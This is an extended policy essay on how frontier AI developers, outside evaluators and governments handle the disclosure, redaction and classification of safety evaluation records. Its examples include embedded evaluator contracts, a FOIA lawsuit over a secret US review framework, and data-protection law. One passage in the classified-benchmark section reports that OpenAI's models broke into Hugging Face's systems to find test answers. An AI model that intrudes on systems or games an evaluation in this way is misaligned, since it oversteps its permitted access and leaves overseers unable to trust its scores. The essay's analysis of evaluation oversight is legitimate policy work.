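Some criteria are alternatives, so the comparison used a total of 23. Of these, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Individual tests met fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions in the same report. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying what their competitors already publish.

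The omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, in which models had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later used a harder format in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so there is no reason to suspect concealment, but a reader of the first result would have underestimated o3.

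Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is rough. Even so, comparing the model with experts gives a very different impression of its danger than comparing it with earlier models.

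All three people who scored the reports had helped write STREAM, and they judged the companies by a standard that did not exist when the reports came out. They let the companies challenge the results before publication. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and some competitors had published too little to compare. The models are now old, and the figures describe developers' habits in 2025 better than those of today.

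When publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. This could work well for elicitation methods and weapons questions. Readers learn almost nothing from "we reviewed the methodology", so the statement needs to be specific, such as "We reviewed the 33 questions and 20 of them require planning, not just recall."

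### Results with and without safeguards

A model that refuses every dangerous request may be harmless, or it may have a dangerous ability behind a safeguard that somebody will eventually defeat. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing the model both without and with safeguards to tell which is true. The first test estimates what an attacker with full control of the model could do, and the second shows how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach.

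| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to offer online or to publish the weights | Probably safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Possibly safe online, but the weights must stay private and secure | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

Only the result without safeguards indicates how dangerous a theft of the weights would be, and a safeguard that survived every known attack may still fail against the next one. But reporting results both with and without safeguards exposes much more than reporting either alone.

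Bowen and colleagues surveyed practice up to early 2025 and found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic reported only results from a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps because they could not get any other version.

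A developer might object that publishing a high score measured without safeguards shows people which model is worth stealing or attacking. This is a weak reason to withhold a broad result, since developers already advertise how capable their models are, but a better reason to withhold the detailed breakdown. The same paper accepts that a company could publish only whether the model crossed a threshold and give the details to a government body.

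### Telling defenders first

Software security researchers have long dealt with a similar conflict. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, gives the maker a limited time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. The delay lets users get the fix before attackers learn about the flaw, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring it indefinitely.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to abilities that could be used for both attack and defence. A "finder", such as a developer or independent researcher, reports the ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator checks the report and passes it on to "defenders", including specialist agencies and companies. For example, if a developer finds before release that its model can break into power stations' control systems,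 the agency responsible for energy could learn of this early and work with the developer to find and repair the flaws using the same model.

The comparison with software is limited because a software flaw usually has one maker who can patch it, while a dangerous ability may have no single maker and no patch. In the paper's biological example, an improvement to a freely available design tool makes it easier to design pathogens. No patch can fix people's vulnerability to those pathogens, so governments can at best track progress and gradually develop countermeasures. A 90-day deadline would be far too short for that, and other developers may reach the same ability while the defenders prepare.

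Another problem is that many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed found existing definitions of a reportable ability too vague. A company afraid of penalties might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one afraid of losing legal protection might report too little. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that Congress appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties, and that developers set up a clear way for outsiders to contact them. They wrote the paper when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 still required some reports. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

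The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic said it had received the evidence only verbally, is a good argument for agreeing on a coordinated disclosure process in advance. Under such a process, Anthropic would have received the method early enough to test it, and officials would have had a written record of the company's response.

### What developers and evaluators hide from each other

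So far the evaluator has had the whole record and only had to decide whom to share it with. An outside evaluator often starts with much less, and has secrets of its own. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to describe the resulting conflict. Let P<sub>D</sub> be the information a developer wants to hide and R<sub>E</sub> the information an evaluator needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap (P<sub>D</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to hide.

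Developers want to protect their weights, architecture, training methods and data. They may also hide how their safeguards work, since a leak could help someone bypass them. But an evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, and may need the training data to tell whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer. The probabilities the model assigns to each token let an evaluator get a precise result from fewer attempts, but they can reveal details of the architecture.

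Even the exact version of the model can be sensitive information. A developer has an incentive to give evaluators a cautious version and then sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would let evaluators and customers compare versions without learning how they work.

Evaluators mainly need to hide their methods and questions, partly to keep the questions out of the developer's training data. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual reasoning puzzles, tested o3 on a semi-private set and held back the fully private one because the model ran on its developer's servers, where the puzzles could be exposed. But the developer has a reasonable interest in seeing a question before it accepts that its model failed.

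Cryptography or special hardware might eventually let a developer and an evaluator run a test without showing each other the model or the questions. Until then, they have to rely on contracts and each other's security. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for several developers, is an obvious target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an access key for public models in March 2026 and used up its credits, then probed METR's systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

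### The contracts of embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026 developers began to let evaluators work inside their offices, which gives evaluators more access but lets developers control the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

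A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary. Apollo and Transluce have published theirs in some detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Agreed areas, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
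| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

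According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because a developer's most capable model may spend months in internal use before the public hears of it. An unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than relying on the managers whose work is under review, but the committee belongs to the same organisation. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

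Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms requiring Apollo to either confirm the information independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. This protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning is most valuable when the company would rather not confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to give an attestation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

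Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise.

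*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable if the assessors have found a working attack, but delaying a finding that a test had too few questions makes nobody safer and mainly protects the company's reputation.

### How much the redactions matter

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports METR's first results after the October announcement, shows how these terms can work in practice. It examines how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, which matters because fast progress could outrun safety work. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so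 readers at least know roughly what is missing.

By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it explicitly mentioned. The later assessment involved deeper access, and tighter limits on what evaluators can disclose may be unavoidable when a company shows them its most valuable secrets.

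Details missing from the public version of a record can affect a judgement of risk. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was also just under two, but Anthropic added that exceeding two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. However, it says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

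### Helping attackers or hiding weak tests

The case for secrecy rests mostly on reasoning about what an attacker could do. The Frontier Model Forum explains plausibly how a named weakness or a detailed threat model could help someone cause harm, but cites no case in which a published evaluation did so. There is some indirect evidence. Bowen and colleagues point out that attack techniques developed on open-weight models can work on closed ones. A published method may therefore be useful against models other than the one in the report. The break-in at Hugging Face and the attempts on METR's systems also suggest that evaluation material is worth stealing.

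The lack of a known case of harm is not very reassuring. Attackers have no reason to reveal what they read, and developers have usually withheld the most useful parts, which may have prevented harm. But the evidence concerns working attacks, answer keys and precise methods, and gives little reason to hide how many questions a test had or how well people did on it.

METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report provides more direct evidence that limited disclosure hides weak tests (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It considered the report's evidence inadequate. For its review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to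 more than two dozen questions.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because other evidence had since appeared. The weak survey had made a correct conclusion look better supported than it was, which could be a much bigger problem with a more capable model.

METR caught these faults through private access, which suggests that the public does not need the data for simple errors to be found. This argument for secrecy is less convincing when experts disagree about what the evidence means, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment had several plausible interpretations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that society cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgements because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A handful of embedded evaluators cannot replace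 the wider debate through which a young science improves its methods.

Most of an evaluation record can be published with little security risk. Sample sizes, missing answers, human baselines, margins of error and the results that would change the developer's mind help readers find a weak test and are of almost no use to an attacker, so developers should publish them by default. Transparency and security conflict over elicitation, realistic sample questions and the details of safeguards. For these, a specific statement from an independent reviewer is usually the best substitute for publication.

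Neither concern explains Anthropic's redactions in the October assessment, which the company described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Slowing competitors may sometimes serve safety as well as profit, but it is a different aim from stopping attackers. A right to redact any non-public information is much broader than either aim requires. Apollo's terms are better because they rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Even that rule is hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence, and the company can object to disclosing that evidence instead.

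## Evaluation records in government hands

A developer that tests its own model mostly decides what to publish, but once a government runs the test or receives the developer's record, officials make much of that decision. They can classify records that the government produces, and the law usually requires them to protect commercial secrets that companies hand over. The main US system for government testing of frontier models is voluntary, and its rules are secret. California, New York and the EU instead require developers to file certain reports, most of which the public cannot read in full.

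### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its testing system covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold. The NSA director decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The order does not describe the tests or state the threshold. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

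The remaining steps are voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

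In return, the order provides for "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protection, and for limits on how the government may use and disclose the information it receives. It leaves the details open, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine them closely before opting in. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

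The order asks for access to the model, not for the developer's own evaluation record. The government therefore produces a new record, which it can classify even if the developer's tests of the same model are unclassified, so the engineers who built a model might not be allowed to read a finding about it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) advises developers to consider getting security clearances for the staff involved. Those employees could read a classified finding, but unless the agency also wrote an unclassified version, they could not explain it to uncleared colleagues who had to fix the problem.

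### What is known about the August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it.

Most of the available details come from Axios, whose reporting the nonprofit Protect Democracy summarises in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either part of that description. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's employees have restricted access. If that restriction is strict, engineers may be unable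 to work on the model during the month when officials are most likely to find a problem.

The White House went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

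Critics also doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and OpenAI had agreed in June to limit new models to partners vetted by the government. A developer might reasonably conclude that accepting a voluntary 30-day review was safer than refusing. But without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework itself pressures companies that decline.

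### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the legal basis for the scheme, and information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the same order to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. On 1 September it sued four agencies to speed up their answers. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review.

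The White House science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus published images of them and found that the government had redacted nearly everything of substance (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions, but not what the framework required of developers.

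Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government nevertheless declined to produce the key documents. The fullest account of its reply is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article from a small news site. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records that it had found, a total of 60 pages. An accompanying index listed them:

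| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same statute, and confidential business information |

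The index is more informative than the 132 pages. The framework is only seven pages, so it probably lacks a detailed set of tests. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, so the government was clearing customers for early access about five weeks before it finished the framework. When asked for the scheme's legal basis, the government identified only the draft executive order.

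One of the more convincing grounds for secrecy concerns the list of partners. The government says it derived the list from companies' confidential customer lists, which businesses normally keep private.

The national security claim over the framework is harder to accept, because that exemption covers only properly classified records. In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". An agency can classify a document after somebody requests it if a senior official takes responsibility and the government has not already released it publicly. The government may have classified the framework this way, but Protect Democracy points out that the executive order calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified.

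The claim of privilege also looks weak for a finished policy that officials discussed with outside companies. In 2013 a federal court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely. The cybersecurity statute mainly protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a policy that the government wrote itself hardly fits that description. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of early November.

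Even a successful request may come too late to be useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* says that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Open models catch up quickly, so someone who requested a test result on the day of a model's release might receive it at about the time anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

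### What the American testing centre still publishes

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used to be the most obvious source of public evaluation results. On 10 June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that, according to several unnamed people, the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

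On 23 July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. It gave the number and type of browser flaws in the test, compared K3 with other open and closed models, and disclosed that the testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. Browser defenders can use these results to judge how urgent the threat is, but the figures alone would not help anyone write an attack.

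The publication rules out a complete and lasting ban from June onwards, but not a narrower one. The order may have covered only American models, for instance, or officials may have made an exception for work with an ally. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, released in June, also concerned a Chinese open-weight model. The centre can download and test such models without the developer's permission, so it has no confidentiality agreement to respect. Publishing evidence that Chinese models lag behind American ones also suits the administration.

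In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the same story (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026), staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An evaluator that answers to political officials may be pressured over its findings, and that pressure is much harder to notice if the evaluator publishes nothing.

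The Congressional Research Service notes that older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre's parent agency access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests either.

Britain's institute could publish more results itself, but it needs access to the models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the August framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK may no longer be able to check the most capable American models before release.

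### Who can withhold a company's records

The secrecy of the August framework concerns documents that the government wrote. When a company supplies the record, FOIA's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that such information counted as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now generally qualifies if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An embarrassing test score could easily be exempt on this basis, even if it is not a trade secret.

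Under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency decides whether to withhold a record, and the company can sue to stop a release. A requester can also sue if the agency withholds the record. The judge can read it in private, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security. The Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, so if officials read a developer's record on the developer's own computer and take no copy, there may be nothing for the public to request.

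California's SB 53 lets a developer decide, without prior approval, what to redact from its published safety framework and model reports. The redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state attorney general could demand that version during an investigation, but may have no reason to open one if the redactions hide the problem.

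Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries and safety incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies. From 2027 it must also publish anonymised information about incidents each year, so readers may not learn which companies were responsible.

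As first passed, New York's RAISE Act would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers would also have had to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The amended act probably gives developers much the same freedom to redact as California law does.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Early deletion leaves less for a thief to steal but can also destroy evidence. The Code of Practice's ten-year retention rule partly solves the evidence problem, but the surviving copy stays with the company whose conduct may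 be in question.

A journalist can request evaluation records held by the Commission under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse on public security grounds, without having to weigh that interest. The journalist can challenge either refusal before the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, though the Ombudsman cannot order a release.

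| Rule | Who decides what to withhold | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act | The federal agency that holds the record | A federal judge, if a requester sues |
| SB 53, published documents | The developer | California's attorney general |
| SB 53, reports filed with the state | The legislature, which exempted them in advance | Officials who receive the reports |
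| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably the developer and the state, as in California | The new state office and the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission or national authority | EU or national courts, and the relevant ombudsman |

Developers have the most freedom under California's rule for published documents, because the company that benefits from a redaction also makes it and no regulator automatically receives the full text. FOIA offers a better check in principle, since a judge with no stake can read the record, but the process is slow and someone has to pay for a lawsuit.

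### The case for a classified benchmark

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If a developer trained a model on them, deliberately or by accident, the score would no longer measure the model's real ability. A developer that knew the exact threshold for the 30-day review could also try to avoid the review by keeping its model's score just below it. Models may also look for the answers themselves, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

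Classification also keeps useful information from attackers. A detailed result can show which kinds of systems a model attacks most reliably, and therefore which defences are weakest. If the NSA's tests include unpatched flaws in real software, publishing those flaws would endanger everyone who uses it.

These arguments apply to the questions, answers and detailed results, but they are much less convincing for the rules of the scheme. The government could publish what kinds of ability it tests, how long a review lasts, who takes part in the decision and how a developer can appeal. This information would not help anyone cheat on the test or attack a computer.

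### The case against

Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified standard. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria. The order partly addresses this uncertainty by letting developers ask about a model during development. But a yes-or-no answer does not help a developer prepare for the next model, and a company can hardly challenge a mistaken result if it cannot see how the agency reached it. Foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

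Outsiders cannot check the results either. Government evaluators can make mistakes like those METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, and far fewer people can find them when the record is classified. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may sometimes have an interest in leaving a flaw unfixed. There is no public evidence that this interest has affected a designation, but the public has little reason to rule it out because only a few officials can see the process.

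Secrecy also makes a temporary arrangement harder to correct. An article quoted in a declaration for the lawsuit, published by Protect Democracy (2026), warns that White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance" without public input. Levi and colleagues also think the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight. If it does, Congress may copy rules that almost nobody outside the government and a few large companies has been able to criticise.

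### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the tests classified. Its main criticism is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. One change would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government, and many already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity.

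Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme for approving the cloud services they use. The federation accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. It also argues that the centres have no stake in the result because they do not depend on funding from AI developers.

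That makes the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government. Several work mainly for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to criticise an important customer. They could still catch technical mistakes, which would be a real improvement. The public would benefit more if the assessors also published a short unclassified statement giving the number of tests, whether the agency had applied its threshold consistently, and any disagreement with the final decision.

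The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function. A regional electricity company might qualify, for example, because many people rely on it and it has a team that can test and repair its systems. A small hospital that met the criteria could apply even if it had never been an important customer of an AI company.

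The government could publish the criteria immediately, without naming any partner and with very little security risk. This would make favouritism easier to detect, since a company that met the criteria but failed to get access could ask why.

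## What sensitive-data law suggests, for and against a special category

Several laws already attach special duties to a particular kind of data, as a special category for weights or evaluation records would. The strictest is the born-secret rule for nuclear information. Laws on sensitive personal and national data are a better comparison, because they apply to ordinary companies that hold large amounts of data and use it every day. Serious critics of these laws think the law should regulate what people do with data instead of sorting it into kinds.

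### Three laws that sort data by kind

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a US Justice Department rule on bulk personal data, and China's Data Security Law classify data differently.

| | GDPR Article 9 | US bulk-data rule | Chinese "important" and "core" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Personal data about health, ethnicity, politics, beliefs, union membership, sex life or genes, and biometric data used to identify someone | Americans' genetic and similar biological data, biometrics, health, finances, precise location and certain identifiers | Data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health |
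| Trigger | The content of the data | Its content, its quantity and a foreign recipient | Usually a catalogue or notice from the authorities |
| Duties | No processing unless an exception applies | No sale to six named countries or people tied to them, and security conditions for some other dealings | A responsible officer, regular risk assessments, and official approval before export |
| End | When nobody can reasonably identify the person | When the data is lawfully and widely public | When the authorities revise the catalogue |

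The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers even storing it, so an organisation that holds such data needs an exception. The ten exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, scientific research, and information that the person has plainly made public. *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2025) traces the idea of a special category to European privacy laws of the 1970s, whose drafters knew from the continent's recent history how badly such information could be misused.

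The category covers more than the types of data on the list. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put certain officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that Article 9 applied because a declaration that names a man's husband reveals his sexual orientation, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

The Justice Department's rule, in force since April 2025, is meant to stop foreign governments from using Americans' data for espionage or blackmail. It applies above certain quantities, such as genomic data on more than 100 people or health data on more than 10,000. A forbidden sale remains illegal even if the people concerned consent to it. The rule also applies to data that has been encrypted or stripped of names, because a capable state might reverse either step.

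Chinese law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, so important data need not concern a person. Core data is a smaller class with stricter rules, covering matters such as national security and the "lifelines" of the economy. Since March 2024, companies exporting data have had to treat it as important only if the authorities have told them it is or have published a catalogue that includes it. Under a national standard from the same year, holders should grade data again after certain changes, such as merging it with other data.

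Only the Chinese definition is broad enough to cover weights on the basis of a model's capabilities. China has apparently not applied it that way to general-purpose models, since Moonshot was able to release K3's weights worldwide. An evaluation record describing unrepaired flaws in China's power grid would fit the definition more clearly. The European and American rules apply to weights or records only if they contain data about people.

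### What makes information sensitive

Ohm (2015), in *Sensitive Information*, surveyed dozens of privacy laws to find what their protected categories had in common. He identified four factors: the information can lead to serious harm, the harm is fairly probable, people usually share the information in confidence, and most people have reason to care about the risk. He also recommended that lawmakers borrow threat modelling from computer security.

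Weights with a tested ability to break into important computer systems clearly meet the first factor. The probability of harm depends on who could get the file and whether an equally capable one is already public. Whether information was shared in confidence is a poor test for weights, because a model doesn't gain its hacking ability through a confidential disclosure. It is a worse test for evaluation records, because developers share nearly everything about their tests in confidence, including results that are merely embarrassing. If lawmakers borrow Ohm's approach, they should adopt its threat modelling but not its confidentiality factor.

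### Duties that apply before harm occurs

A hospital has to protect a patient's diagnosis before a leak harms anyone. This duty to act early is the best argument for a special category, because compensation cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again.

The argument is even stronger for weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and the victims of an attack may never have heard of the developer. California's reporting rule takes the opposite approach and applies to a theft of weights only after someone dies or is injured.

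A hospital knows that a diagnosis is sensitive as soon as a doctor writes it down, but a developer has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous. Until then, the law can only rely on an indirect sign, such as the amount of computing power used in training. That seems acceptable for a short period if the duty is to guard the model, because guarding a harmless model for a few weeks is a small burden. Keeping it off the market would be a much larger one.

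For evaluation records, the argument holds for answer keys on weapons and for attacks that still work, but not for scores and conclusions. A leaked diagnosis hurts the person it describes, while a published bad score mostly hurts the developer and may help everyone else. For example, a bank that sees the score may decide not to connect the model to its payment system. A duty of secrecy that applies in advance could keep the bank from seeing the score, and so cause the harm the duty was meant to prevent.

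### A line that is easy to follow

Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, compares laws that cover a sensitive kind of data with laws that cover a use of data. A legislature worried about facial recognition could regulate every faceprint (a numerical description of a face), or only the act of identifying someone from one. Companies have complained that the first approach also affects a video app that turns its users into cartoons. But Ohm thinks this approach draws a clearer line, because companies have to find the faceprints they hold, label them and handle them differently.

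This can lead a company to split a database in two, for example, and let only a few employees open the half that records diagnoses and sexual orientation. Ohm also argues that narrow categories let legislators settle the details themselves, so regulators with small budgets can spend their time on enforcement. The privacy division of the US Federal Trade Commission had only about 40 to 45 employees in 2023.

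Model weights are easy to find and label because they are enormous files in a few standard formats, but they are very hard to split. An engineer can't separate out a model's hacking ability the way a database administrator can move a column of diagnoses to a safer disk, because many of the same numbers also help the model write ordinary spreadsheet formulas. The nearest equivalent is filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. The label therefore applies to the whole file, and a company that uses the model only for invoices needs the same safeguards as one that uses it to test a power station's defences.

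Evaluation records are harder to find than weights, since they include chat logs, spreadsheets and notes on an engineer's laptop, but unlike weights, people can read them and divide them up. An evaluator can keep the answer key and the scores in separate folders and give different people access to each. Ohm's argument therefore suits records better than weights, provided the law makes developers separate the parts and doesn't put one label on all of them.

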